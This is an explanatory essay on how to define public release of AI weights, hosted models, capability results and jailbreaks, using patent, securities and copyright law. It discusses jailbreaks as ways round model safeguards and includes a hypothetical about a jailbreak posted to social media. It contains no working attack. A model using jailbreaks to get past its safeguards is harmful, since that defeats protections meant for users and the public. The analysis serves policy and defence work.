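# What counts as public release of AI capabilities, model weights and jailbreaks

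## What can be released, and who counts as the public?

AI companies release models in several ways, and there is no single agreed definition of which ones count as "public release." A company could post a model's files for anyone to download. It could keep the files on its own servers and let customers send requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. It could limit that same access to fifty firms it chooses. Or it could publish a paper on what the model can do without letting any outsider use it.

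The download is clearly a public release, but the other cases are open to argument. The distinction matters because laws, companies' safety policies and forecasting questions often depend on what counts as public release, and the people who drafted them had different tests in mind.

All four arrangements exist. The French company Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4, a model with about one trillion parameters, to API users on 6 October 2026 and put the files on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. In spring 2026 the US developer Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing*. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had neither released nor named, according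 to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

### Four things that a developer or researcher can release

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model on their own machines, train it further, copy it and give it to others, all without the developer's knowledge. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but if the download is gated, they must first accept terms or wait for approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that most models called "open source" come without their training code or data. This hinders a scientist who wants to reproduce the training much more than someone who wants to misuse the model, since the weights are what a person needs to retrain it and remove its safeguards.

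With hosted access, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud provider, and the user works through an app or an API. The user gets answers, and sometimes the option to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data), within limits that the provider sets. A provider can therefore give customers access to a model without giving them access to everything it can do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable, which Anthropic built for broader release, has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology, while only vetted organisations may use Mythos.

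A capability result is a finding that a model can do something, with or without the means to reproduce it. Some results are more useful to readers than others. In September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in mathematics but did not say which, and some mathematicians complained that they could not verify claims without proofs. The October manuscripts supplied proofs, many of them also in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Mathematicians can check these proofs and build on them without access to the model, but they cannot give it new problems, and OpenAI did not publish the prompts it had used. If knowing that something is possible helps others do it, even announcing a result could pose an information hazard, a risk that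 arises from the spread of true information.

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests. An exploit is working code or a method for taking advantage of a software vulnerability. Neither gives anyone a model, but a jailbreak can let people do more with a model they can already use. For example, a customer who has only the safeguarded version of a hosted model might use one to get some of what the developer reserved for vetted users. The provider of a hosted model can change its filters, which may stop the jailbreak from working, but someone who has downloaded a model's weights can keep the vulnerable version indefinitely.

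### A scale of access

Researchers have often described release as a matter of degree. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts earlier definitions of AI openness into those that treat it as a gradient, a score or a binary. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) presents an early gradient with six levels, based on systems publicised from 2018 to 2022.

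| Level | What outsiders get | Example from the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access, though the developer may announce that the system exists | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a period | GPT-2, which OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Simple use through an interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Requests from the user's own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 |
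| Downloadable | The model itself, without some other parts, such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including training data and code | BLOOM |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a newer version with seven rows. It has no staged level, separates API access for queries from API access for fine-tuning, and distinguishes open releases by what their licences restrict.

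Scales like these rank releases mainly by how much the developer hands over, while "public" mostly describes who receives it. Solaiman allowed for this difference by treating gating as a separate choice. A developer may restrict hosted access, API access or a download to approved people, or open any of them to everyone. A model that only twenty approved laboratories can download therefore sits further along the scale than a chatbot that anyone with a browser can use, but the chatbot has a better claim to be public. The staged level describes a timetable and doesn't specify much about who has access at any given moment. Even the fully closed level includes systems that the developer has publicly announced.

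Some writers do draw a line across the scale. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws it at the point where anyone can download the weights, because the developer loses operational control there. That line works well for questions about control, but it doesn't settle what "public" means. The same paper calls Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model, "publicly available", and treats Mythos as a model that Anthropic did not release publicly. On that usage, the boundary of public release falls between two hosted models, far from the point where anyone can download the weights.

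### Five properties behind the word "public"

The word "public" is more useful when broken into five properties: who may obtain the thing, whether they could find it, whether it reached them, whether they may pass it on, and whether they can use it. Each test in law or policy depends on only some of these.

The plainest test of whether a release is public is who has permission to use it. Anyone may download the Mistral weights. Security teams and life scientists may apply for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic decides whom to admit, which makes it a limited release, meaning one available only to recipients the developer has selected. Selecting more recipients does not obviously make a release public. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and it is hard to say how many selected firms would count as the public.

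Something can be open to everyone and still be impossible to find, such as a file on an unprotected server with no link or search entry leading to it. Released material can also become harder to find later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that when GitHub or Hugging Face takes a model down, casual users struggle to get a copy, but motivated users can still find versions that others have stored or posted elsewhere.

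Legal tests for public release differ sharply on whether a thing must have reached people or only have been available to them. An accessibility test is met if members of the public could have obtained the thing, while a dissemination test requires that someone distributed it so as to reach them. A thesis that sits unread for a year in the open, catalogued stacks of a university library passes an accessibility test but fails a dissemination test. Patent law relies largely on accessibility, while securities law and parts of copyright law lean towards dissemination. Export-control law has its own category of "published" technology.

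Recipients may also be under an onward-sharing restriction, a duty not to pass on what they receive. Licences can impose narrower limits. Mistral's lets people train Large 4 further and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate licence, news.at reports. Such terms bind only those who respect them or fear enforcement. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition, and concludes that technical access to weights is the more pressing concern. Solaiman argues that gated downloads still create a barrier, although a developer cannot fully monitor whether approved users send the weights to others. Users of a hosted model have no weights to send, but they can share a password, a screen or the model's answers.

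Released weights can still be hard to use. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what is available from what is accessible, and illustrates the gap with hardware costs. Running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally, even at reduced numerical precision, took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Every example in the documentation for Mistral Large 4 also uses eight graphics processors. The barrier is lower than the purchase price suggests, because people can rent such machines, and smaller models distilled from large ones can run on a personal computer. But API customers need no such hardware, so many people who could do nothing with the weights of Large 4 could use its hosted preview. In terms of practical use, hosted access can therefore be more public than released weights.

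Cost also affects who could do harm. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that misuse risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors because of the compute and expertise needed to serve and fine-tune the largest open-weight models. This is a reason to consider how easily people can use the weights when estimating danger, but a weaker reason to call the weights private, since prices fall and the files remain in circulation.

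### What a developer can take back

Whether the developer can undo a release matters however many of the five properties it has. A developer that hosts a model can update the filters, cut off a user, watch for misuse or shut the model down. Anthropic's notices about Claude Mythos 5 record a withdrawal. The company told customers that the model was unavailable, and later restored it to a set of US organisations after the US government lifted export controls and gave its approval.

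*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that if serious harm appears after model weights have been downloaded, the developer cannot undo the release or make users adopt a repaired version. Users who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to refuse the repair. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse an open release.

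This gives developers a reason to begin with hosted access, as Mistral did. In the roughly three weeks between preview and download, Mistral trained Large 4 further and drew on users' feedback, so the weights it posted are for a better model than the one API users first tried. But weights can leak before their planned release, as Stable Diffusion's did in 2022, 12 days after Stability AI first offered the image generator as a hosted model.

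Even hosted access is only partly reversible. A firm that used Mythos Preview to find flaws in its software keeps the list of flaws after its account closes. Capability results and jailbreaks are even harder to take back because people can't be made to forget them, although a provider can make a jailbreak useless against its own hosted model.

### Who needs an answer, and what a mistake costs

When regulators misjudge whether something is public, the consequences depend on the kind of rule they are applying. Some rules relax once a thing is public or open. The EU's AI Act, for instance, has lighter duties for freely licensed models, unless they pose systemic risk. If a rule lifts controls on public material, wrongly classifying something as public frees material that few people had, while wrongly classifying it as non-public keeps law-abiding firms under restrictions on files that anyone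 can download. Other rules add duties at the moment of release. Under these rules, treating a trial with fifty firms as a public release imposes the obligations of a mass product on it, and failing to count a widely used model as released lets it escape scrutiny.

Developers usually have to decide before a release whether it counts as public under their own safety policies. Zhang notes that a model that crosses a relatively high danger threshold in such a policy may not be released to the public at all. A developer that wrongly counts a limited trial as public release may cancel work that would have helped defenders. If it wrongly counts a public release as a limited trial, safeguards meant for a few trusted partners have to hold against everyone, and if it released the model's weights, the mistake can't be undone.

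Researchers often struggle to check claims about models with restricted access. Gizmodo observed that Mythos Preview was extremely hard to evaluate for anyone outside the few organisations that could use it. A researcher who assumes such a model is public may rely on results that hardly anyone can test. Jailbreaks and exploits carry a different risk, because someone who wrongly believes one is already public may publish details that only a handful of people had. Wrongly assuming that it is still secret may leave defenders unaware of a method that attackers are already sharing.

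Forecasters need to know when a model counts as released, as well as whether it does. Suppose they were asked in September 2026 whether Mistral would release Large 4 by 15 October. The answer is yes if the API preview of 6 October counts, but no if release means publishing the weights, which happened on 29 October. Anthropic's models raise the same difficulty. Around fifty organisations had Mythos Preview in the spring, but the general public had to wait until June for Fable 5, a hosted model with safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) called Fable 5 "a public version". A forecaster could predict the date of each of these events correctly and still lose points because whoever settled the question defined "release" differently.

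## Is it enough that someone could have found it? The patent tests

Patent law has unusually detailed rules on when something becomes public, because nobody can patent what was already public. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, and in return the inventor has to describe it. Lawyers call material that was public before the patent application "prior art" in the US and "the state of the art" in Europe. To decide what belongs in it, they need to know when each item was published.

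The research institute SRI International applied for patents on detecting intruders in computer networks on 9 November 1998. US law at the time barred a patent if a printed publication had described the invention more than a year before the application. SRI had put a paper describing its method on its website on 10 November 1997, so it met the deadline by one day. But one of the inventors had also left a copy on an SRI server for a week in August 1997, and the companies that SRI was suing argued that this invalidated four patents.

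The current US statute also covers anything "otherwise available to the public" before the filing date, with some exceptions, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO, 2013). The European Patent Convention has a similar phrase, "made available to the public", and neither phrase requires that anyone read the material.

### The US test

The USPTO's *"Printed Publications" as Prior Art* (2024), part of the manual for American patent examiners, sets out the rule that a document counts if people interested in the subject and with ordinary skill in it could have located it with reasonable diligence. A video, a forum post or a social media post can also qualify. If the document was accessible in this sense, nobody has to prove that a particular person looked at it.

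Much of the law on what "could have located it" means comes from disputes about student theses. *In re Hall* (1986), decided by the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, concerned a doctoral thesis that Freiburg University's library had received in November 1977. The librarian couldn't give the exact day the thesis was catalogued, but said it was "most probably" available by early December, more than two months before the critical date. The court accepted the library's usual practice as evidence of the date. It also held that a single catalogued thesis in one German library was accessible enough, rejecting the applicant's argument that it was not.

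Three years later the same court, the Federal Circuit, reached the opposite result in *In Re Marshall W. Cronyn* (1989). Three undergraduates at Reed College had described a professor's chemical compound in their theses. Anyone could examine the theses, and cards in the library gave their titles, but the college had filed the cards by student name. The chemistry library kept about 450 of the cards in a shoebox. A chemist searching for the compound would have had no reason to look up those three students, so the court held that the theses weren't publications. Judge Mayer dissented because he thought that open shelves and even an odd index were enough, and that the quality of an index should be only one factor.

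The same problem arises online. The USPTO manual describes *Acceleration Bay v. Activision Blizzard* (2018), a case about a technical report on a university website that listed reports only by author or year. The site's keyword search was unreliable, so a researcher might have had to skim hundreds of titles. The court agreed that the report was not a printed publication, even though anyone could have opened it.

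An index helps to show that people could find something, but it isn't essential. In the Federal Circuit's *In Re Carol F. Klopfenstein and John L. Brent, Jr* (2004), food scientists had pasted fourteen printed slides onto poster boards and displayed them for two and a half days at a meeting of cereal chemists, then for less than a day at Kansas State University. They handed out no copies, and no library catalogued the slides. Two years later they applied for a patent on the same process, and the court held that their own poster barred it. It weighed four factors:

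- how long the display lasted, since viewers need time to take in and record what they see;
- how expert the audience was, since specialists are more likely to notice and remember what is new;
- whether the presenters could reasonably expect that nobody would copy the material, because of a notice, an agreement or professional custom;
- how easy the material was to copy.

All four factors weighed against the applicants. Cereal chemists could view the poster for about three days, no notice prohibited notes or photographs, and the new finding took up only a few slides of short bullet points.

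The paper that SRI kept on a server for a week in August 1997 fell between the thesis cases and the poster. According to the Federal Circuit's *SRI International, Inc. v. Internet Security Systems, Inc.* (2008), Phillip Porras, one of the inventors, had emailed the paper to the chair of a conference and given him the address of a backup copy on SRI's file-exchange (FTP) server. The server was open to outsiders. The file was in a folder named after the project, EMERALD, but its own name, "ndss98.ps", said little about its contents. Two of the three judges compared this to putting up posters at "an unpublicized conference with no attendees". They overturned the lower court's finding that the paper was public and sent the question back for more evidence, without ruling that the paper was private.

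The majority in that case doubted that anyone outside the review committee would have looked for this paper in a subfolder of SRI's server. Judge Moore replied in dissent that a searcher need only be looking for information on the paper's subject, not for the paper itself. Porras had repeatedly sent specialists to the server for other EMERALD papers, and newsgroup users had mentioned the server about seventy times. A specialist who opened it would have found two main folders, one of them containing the EMERALD folder. In her view, anyone interested in intrusion detection could have come across the paper by browsing.

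### How many recipients make a public?

Courts have given less weight to how many people receive a document than to whether they may share it. The USPTO manual describes two contrasting cases. In *Massachusetts Institute of Technology v. AB Fortia* (1985), the court treated a paper as published after a speaker read it at an open scientific meeting and six people received written copies with no restrictions. In *Northern Telecom v. Datapoint* (1990), about fifty organisations working on a military computer system had received reports on it. The reports were not classified, but one carried a notice against further dissemination and the others were of a kind that normally would. Only people involved in the project could use the library that held them. The court held that public access to the reports was insufficient.

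A document shared with fifty organisations can therefore remain private if they are restricted from sharing it further, while distributing six copies without restriction can make a document public. But according to the manual, a company can't rely on its intention to keep internal documents confidential if it has no policy or agreement to that effect.

### The European test for the web

The European Patent Office (EPO) has a more explicit rule for web pages, which its Boards of Appeal set out in *T 1553/06* (2012), a test case between two Dutch companies, Philips and DSM. Someone had put a description of a display device on an obscure web page. Two and a half months before Philips applied for a patent on the device, a notary found the page through the search engine AltaVista, with a query that included "cathode ray tube" and "three electron beams".

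The board rejected the idea that a document is public merely because it exists on the web. It required "direct and unambiguous access" for at least one member of the public, and held that a document certainly meets this standard if two conditions hold before the filing date:

1. A person could find it with a public search engine, using keywords that all relate to the essence of its content.
2. It stayed at its address long enough for someone under no duty of secrecy to gain direct and unambiguous access.

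The AltaVista page met both conditions, and Philips lost its broadest claim. The board treated these conditions as sufficient to prove availability, so a document that fails them may still be public for another reason. A link on a public page, a post in a discussion forum or someone telling an outsider the address could each be enough. If people could reach the document only by guessing its address, the board would count it as public only if the address was so predictable that they could readily guess it, because guessing any other address is like guessing a password.

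The reference to relevant keywords guards against people hiding documents on the web and producing them years later to destroy a competitor's patent. The board imagined a description of an improved television, stored as an image that a search engine cannot read and indexed only under a meaningless string of characters. Anyone who typed that string would find it, but nobody would think to type it. The example also applies to model weights. A search engine cannot read them either, so whether anyone could find them depends on the name of the file and the text around it.

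The EPO's *Ways of making information available to the public*, from its guide to case law, still sets out this test and adds that an email does not become public merely because it was sent over the internet. Boards have been flexible about the first condition. In a case that Just Patent Law (2023) reported, an applicant objected that nobody had shown that a search engine could find a technical document on a public server of 3GPP, the body that sets mobile phone standards. The board still accepted the upload as publication. SRI's paper was also on an open server, but the outcomes may differ because engineers who follow phone standards have good reason to check 3GPP's server.

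### Products that nobody else can make

People can also learn about an invention by buying it and taking it apart. Under an earlier EPO opinion, G 1/92, the composition of a product on sale belonged to the state of the art if a skilled person could analyse and reproduce the product, whether or not anyone had a reason to try. It was unclear how this applied to products that competitors could buy but not make.

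One of these was ENGAGE 8400, a polymer at issue in a dispute over a patent on material for sealing solar cells. According to GJE's *EPO Enlarged Board of Appeal shines a light on non-reproducible prior art*, the polymer was on sale and described in technical literature, but a skilled person couldn't reproduce it exactly because its manufacturing method was not public. On one reading of G 1/92, the polymer therefore didn't count as prior art at all.

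The EPO's Enlarged Board of Appeal, its highest judicial body, rejected that reading in *G 0001/23* (2025). A product on the market before the filing date stays in the state of the art even if nobody could analyse and reproduce it, and so does technical information about it that was public by then. The IPKat's *Non-reproducible commercial products are prior art (G1/23)* (2025) explains that the board thought the alternative absurd, since a skilled person would have to pretend that a product on the shelves did not exist. The board also took a broader view of reproduction, which can include "repeated obtaining of the product", in the words of the full title of CMS's *EPO Enlarged Board of Appeal's decision G1/23* (2025).

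This reasoning fits open-weight models well. Anyone can copy published weights perfectly, and under G 1/23 the weights would probably be part of the state of the art even if the training data and code were not published.

Releasing a model's weights doesn't necessarily make public everything the model can do. The EPO's Enlarged Board of Appeal said in G 1/92, in a passage quoted in T 1553/06, that a product on sale discloses only its composition or internal structure. It does not disclose properties that appear only when someone exposes it to specially chosen outside conditions, such as a known substance's effect as a medicine. A model's ability to do something after an unusual prompt or further training looks rather similar, but the analogy is loose. The board in T 1553/06 refused to extend the same passage to a web page that people could find only with particular search terms.

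### Six hours at an unlisted address

Suppose a developer uploads a new model's weights to a long, random address on its web server, along with a configuration file that shows how the model's layers fit together. Six hours later it deletes everything. The following week, a rival that independently came up with the same layer design applies for a patent on it in the US and Europe. In one version, nobody ever links to the address. In the other, someone posts the link on a popular forum for machine-learning engineers as soon as the files go up, and says what it leads to.

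If nothing linked to the files, both systems would very likely treat them as private. The American comparison is SRI's paper, which was online for a week in a folder that some specialists knew about, and the European one is the password that a stranger would have to guess.

With the link, the files would probably count as public under both tests. T 1553/06 names hyperlinks and discussion forums as possible ways to gain access. The USPTO manual cites a US case in which a newsgroup post counted as prior art because it was directed at people skilled in the field and had spread sufficiently. Six hours is much shorter than the three days the cereal chemists' poster was displayed, but a file is far easier to copy exactly.

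| Version | Likely answer | Facts that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| No link, US | Not public | A search engine indexed the files under a useful description; specialists already used the same folder and could browse it; the developer gave out copies without restrictions |
| No link, EPO | Not public | The address was the previous model's with the version number raised by one; a relevant search would have found the files; one person with no duty of secrecy had the address |
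| Forum link, US | Public | The forum was closed and its members had agreed to confidentiality; the post gave no hint of what the link led to; it appeared minutes before the deletion |
| Forum link, EPO | Public | Everyone who could see the post owed a duty of secrecy; the files also needed a password; the post appeared too late for anyone to open them |

How long a page must be online is the least certain part of the European test. The board in T 1553/06 refused to set a minimum and left open whether a page online for less than 20 minutes would have counted as public.

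How long the files must stay available also depends on what the patent claims. Anyone could download the configuration file in seconds, and that file alone reveals the layer design. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, fill about a terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. So six hours could be long enough to make the design public but too short for many people to download the model.

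The developer's intentions could matter in the US, where courts have treated an intention to publicise as one factor among several. The EPO board refused to consider intent because it wanted an objective test. A link from a leaker could therefore have the same effect in Europe as one from the developer.

Either side would also need evidence. *EPO – TBA reconsiders the standard of proof required for internet disclosures* (Steinbrener, 2014) reports that European boards use the balance of probabilities to decide whether something was online, with no stricter standard for the internet. In the US, the USPTO presumes that a page was accessible from the moment the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, captured it, and leaves the applicant to argue otherwise. Server logs that show downloads by strangers would help in both systems, though neither requires them.

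### Why a single obscure copy can be enough

The low threshold makes sense given the US courts' stated aim of stopping inventors from taking back what the public already possesses. If a court counts an obscure thesis as public, one applicant loses a monopoly and everybody else remains free to use the invention. Otherwise, people may have to pay for something that was already in a library. But the EPO board recognised that when the public has no practical way of learning about a document, an inventor who discloses the same thing gives the public something new and deserves a patent for it.

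A rule that relaxes safety controls on public material has a different purpose from the patent test, and counting too much as public can do much more damage. The patent test may greatly overstate what a malicious user can get, because it assumes a skilled and diligent searcher, and European boards treat the amount of work involved as irrelevant in principle. The Freiburg thesis was public in this sense, but it would have been of little use to someone with no training in biochemistry who didn't know it existed.

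Even a skilled reader may need to do much more work to get a working result. The same SRI litigation involved an earlier paper that SRI had openly presented at a conference. SRI argued that the paper was only a starting point and that its own team had needed much more time and research to build a workable system. The Federal Circuit still held that the paper was detailed enough to count against one of the patents, largely because the patent itself was no more detailed. That is fair to competitors, since SRI could hardly claim that its patent explained the invention and its paper did not. But the ruling is little help in judging how soon someone could build the system from the paper, which a safety regulator would want to know.

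Patent lawyers also consider what was public before a fixed date, even if it has since disappeared. The cereal chemists' poster came down in 1998 but still blocked a patent application they filed in 2000. Similarly, the files in the six-hour example could defeat a patent years after their deletion, even if nobody had saved a copy. But a malicious user who looked for them the next day would find nothing.

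For some attackers, though, the patent test understates the danger. A group that scans the internet for unprotected servers doesn't need a catalogue, a descriptive file name or a link from a forum to find a file. It might well have found SRI's paper during that week in August, and it could find model weights that both patent systems would treat as private.

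## Must it actually have reached people? The securities and copyright tests

In patent law, a document can count as public if a searcher could have found it, even if nobody read it. That would be a poor rule for the stock market, where anyone who learns important news about a company first can trade before the price reflects it. An executive could put the news on an obscure web page, buy shares a minute later and claim that everyone had the same chance. Under US securities law, whether news is public therefore depends on how the company spread it and, for some purposes, on whether investors had time to react. Copyright law also deals with distribution, but of copies of a work rather than news.

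### Reading the news aloud is only the first step

In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a hole near Timmins, Ontario, and found remarkably rich copper and zinc. It kept the result quiet while it bought the surrounding land, and several insiders bought shares. When rumours spread the following April, the company issued a press release that played down the find and promised a definite statement later. Judge Waterman (1968), in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co*, described how the news got out on the morning of 16 April 1964:

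- At 9:40 Ontario's Minister of Mines released a short statement to the Canadian media.
- From 10:00 until 10:10 or 10:15 the company read a detailed announcement to American financial reporters.
- Shortly before 10:20 a director named Coates, who had left the press conference, phoned his son-in-law, a broker, and ordered 2,000 shares for family trusts.
- At 10:29 the news appeared on the private wire of the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch.
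- At 10:54 it appeared on the Dow Jones ticker tape, which had the widest circulation.

The shares had closed at about $29 the day before and closed at about $36 that afternoon. The trial judge cleared Coates because the company had already made its announcement when he called. The appeals court disagreed. Waterman wrote that reading out a release is "merely the first step in the process of dissemination", and that Coates should at least have waited until the news could reasonably have been expected to appear on the Dow Jones tape. The court also rejected the argument that rumours and scattered Canadian reports had already made the find public. Some of those reports had reached a few New York investment firms, but not investors generally. The insiders' honest belief that the news was out could help them only if it was reasonable.

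The court wanted investors to have equal access to the basic facts, not equal skill at interpreting them, so insiders could keep their analysis to themselves. But it recognised that some news takes longer to understand, and said insiders may not exploit their head start by trading as soon as such news goes out.

### Regulation FD and the company website

Companies can also create an unfair advantage by tipping off favoured investors. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation FD, for "fair disclosure", in 2000 to prevent this. Under eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure*, a company that gives important nonpublic information to certain people, such as brokers or shareholders likely to trade on it, must also disclose it to the public. The public disclosure must happen at the same time if the tip was intentional, and promptly otherwise. The regulation's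 text in the eCFR allows the company to file a Form 8-K, a public report to the SEC, or use another method "reasonably designed to provide broad, non-exclusionary distribution of the information to the public". Because this test is about the method of distribution, the company doesn't have to show that any particular investor read the news.

It was unclear for some years whether posting news on a company's own website was enough. The SEC's guidance in the Federal Register (2008) sets out three questions for deciding whether such information is public:

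1. Is the website a recognised channel? This depends on whether the company has told investors to look there and whether they do.
2. Does the posting make the information available to the market in general? A prominent place on the site, a readable format and regular press coverage all help.
3. Have investors had a reasonable time to react? A famous company's simple announcement needs less time than a complicated one from a company that few people follow.

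The second question is closer to the patent test than the word "dissemination" suggests. The SEC reasoned that investors can easily search the web, so a company whose site they already know doesn't have to send them alerts. A small company may have to do more to draw attention to a posting. The SEC also warns in its guidance that information anyone can open on a website may still not be "public", in which case a company that discusses it privately with an analyst could breach Regulation FD.

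The waiting period applies only to some uses of the word "public". A company that has tipped off an analyst and must now inform everyone else can do so with a posting that passes the first two steps. But it must also pass the third step, the wait, before it can treat the posted information as public and discuss it freely in private. A page posted at 9:00 could therefore satisfy the duty to disclose immediately, yet still be nonpublic for a phone call at 9:05. The Federal Register gives no fixed length for the wait. It cites one fraud case in which the court allowed the market two days to absorb news, and another in which the court refused to set a general rule.

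Even within securities law, some rules use an accessibility test. A footnote to the same guidance says that Rule 144, which covers certain resales of shares, requires information about companies that don't file regular reports to be available, but doesn't require anyone to disseminate it.

### The Netflix post

On 3 July 2012, Netflix chief executive Reed Hastings wrote on his personal Facebook page that customers had watched over a billion hours in June, nearly 50% above the monthly average implied by the company's January announcement. His page had more than 200,000 subscribers, including reporters and research analysts, and JD Supra notes that the post was set to "public", so anyone on the internet could read it. A technology blog picked it up within about an hour, and several news outlets followed. Netflix's share price, already rising that morning, rose from $70.45 at the time of the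 post to $81.72 at the close of the next trading day.

The post would easily have passed the patent test, and it had reached many people. But neither Hastings nor Netflix had ever used that page for company figures or told investors to watch it. In its report on the investigation, the SEC (2013) decided not to take enforcement action, partly to clear up uncertainty about how the rules applied to social media. It said that a post on an executive's personal page without advance notice was "unlikely to qualify" as broad, non-exclusionary distribution, even if the executive had many followers and the news would spread over time. Otherwise, investors would have to monitor a growing number of places for news.

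The SEC later enforced this view against the betting company DraftKings. Before DraftKings published its quarterly results, its public relations firm posted on the chief executive's X and LinkedIn accounts that the company was seeing "really strong growth". The company had never identified those accounts as a channel for investors, according to Covington's *Nonpublic Information Disclosed on CEO’s Social Media Accounts* (2024). NYU Law records a $200,000 penalty.

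### The same jailbreak on two accounts

Regulation FD doesn't cover jailbreaks, but the SEC's three steps can be applied to one. Suppose a researcher posts a working jailbreak for a hosted model, with full details, on an account with 40 followers. Then suppose the account instead has 400,000 followers and has published jailbreaks for years. In both cases, the people who need to hear about it are the model's developer and the businesses that rely on its safeguards, rather than investors.

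| Step | 40 followers | 400,000 followers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised channel | No, because defenders have no reason to watch the account | Yes, if defenders know that jailbreaks appear there |
| Dissemination | Not yet, though reposts or press coverage could change this | Probably, if the post is easy to see and understand |
| Time to react | The wait has not begun | Defenders need time to reproduce the jailbreak and change their filters |

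The audience's expectations matter more than the number of followers. A pop star's account with 400,000 followers would fail the first step for the same reason as Hastings's page, but an account with 3,000 followers could pass if every large developer's security team watched it.

The third step, the waiting period, works badly for jailbreaks. In securities law it restrains insiders, who have a legal duty not to trade until the public has had time to absorb the information. Attackers have no such duty and can use a jailbreak as soon as they see it. Under a safety rule that copied all three steps, a jailbreak would count as nonpublic while attackers had it and the developer had not yet responded. A jailbreak posted from a small account raises a similar problem, because one malicious follower can misuse it without the developer knowing.

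### Copyright and the handing over of copies

The US Copyright Act defines publication as the distribution of copies of a work to the public, by sale or another transfer of ownership, or by rental, lease or lending. Offering copies to a group of people for further distribution, public performance or public display also counts, so a publishing house that offers copies of a book to bookshops has published it before any reader buys one. A public performance or display is not publication by itself, so a novelist who reads her whole book aloud to ten million television viewers has not thereby published it.

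Courts made a similar distinction before the current Act. The opinion in *American Visuals v. Holland* (reproduced on Justia) lists earlier cases in which courts held that an owner did not lose his rights when his song was played in restaurants and on the radio, and that showing a film to thousands of people was only a "limited publication".

The First Circuit (1979) explained that the creator of an unpublished work had a common-law right to copy and profit from it. If the creator allowed a "general" publication without having obtained a statutory copyright, the work passed into the public domain, and anyone could copy or sell it. Creators could show their work to some people without losing their rights, provided the publication was limited.

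The usual definition comes from a dispute over a manuscript called *Gaelic*. Its author, Stewart Edward White, did not want to print it as an ordinary book, but in 1933 he made stencilled copies and sent them to friends and to strangers who asked. According to Quimbee's *White v. Kimmell*, he put no limits on what they did with the copies, and he let one stranger, Margaret Oettinger, make and sell more.

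In *White v. Kimmell* (1950), the trial judge in the Southern District of California described a limited publication as communicating a manuscript's contents to a definite group, for a limited purpose, and without the right to spread, reproduce, distribute or sell it. The Ninth Circuit's *White v. Kimmell et al* (1952) adopted this description almost word for word but reversed his decision. A later case in vLex's *White v. Kimmell* cites the Ninth Circuit's ruling as a finding of general publication. The appeals court said the restriction must cover both the recipients and the purpose, in a passage quoted in vLex's *American Visuals Corporation v. Holland*. White's reluctance to print a book didn't matter much once strangers could copy and sell the text.

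As in the patent cases, it matters a great deal whether recipients may share what they receive. The limited-publication doctrine remained in use after the old common-law system ended, and a federal court in Pennsylvania still quoted it in 2006.

US courts disagree on whether posting a work on a web page publishes it. Some judges have treated posting as publication because any visitor can save a copy. Others see it as public display, which doesn't count as publication by itself. The case for publication is much stronger when a page invites visitors to download a file than when it only shows them a picture.

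### Is a hosted model like a performance?

The definition suggests an analogy for AI models, though only an analogy, and it isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights. Letting people download weights is like distributing copies of a play, since each recipient can keep the text, alter it and stage their own production. Hosted access is like performing the play, since the audience sees it without getting the script. On this view, weights that a few dozen strangers had downloaded would be published, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would not.

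The analogy captures the developer's loss of control well, but it breaks down in several places:

- **Outputs can help someone build a copy.** A theatregoer who remembers a few lines can't reconstruct the play, but a rival can collect a hosted model's answers and train another model to imitate it. The result isn't an exact copy of the weights, though it may reproduce much of what made the original valuable or dangerous. The original would still count as unpublished.
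- **Users can request something new.** Everyone in a theatre sees the same play, whereas a hosted model can write code or find software flaws to order. Users may care about those results far more than about the weights.
- **The developer may use other hosts.** Offering copies to a group so that its members can perform a work publicly counts as publication, as when a studio offers a film to cinemas. By analogy, a developer that offers its weights to several cloud companies so that they can run the model for customers has published it. A developer that serves the same customers from its own computers has not, although the customers might notice no difference.

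The third problem is probably the most awkward for anyone who wants to borrow the copyright definition, because the answer would depend on a business arrangement that is a poor guide to how many people can use the model.

### When the two fields disagree

Both sets of rules can apply to the same document. Suppose a publicly traded AI company writes a report on its new model, with results that would move the share price. Copyright law covers the report's text, and securities law covers the results.

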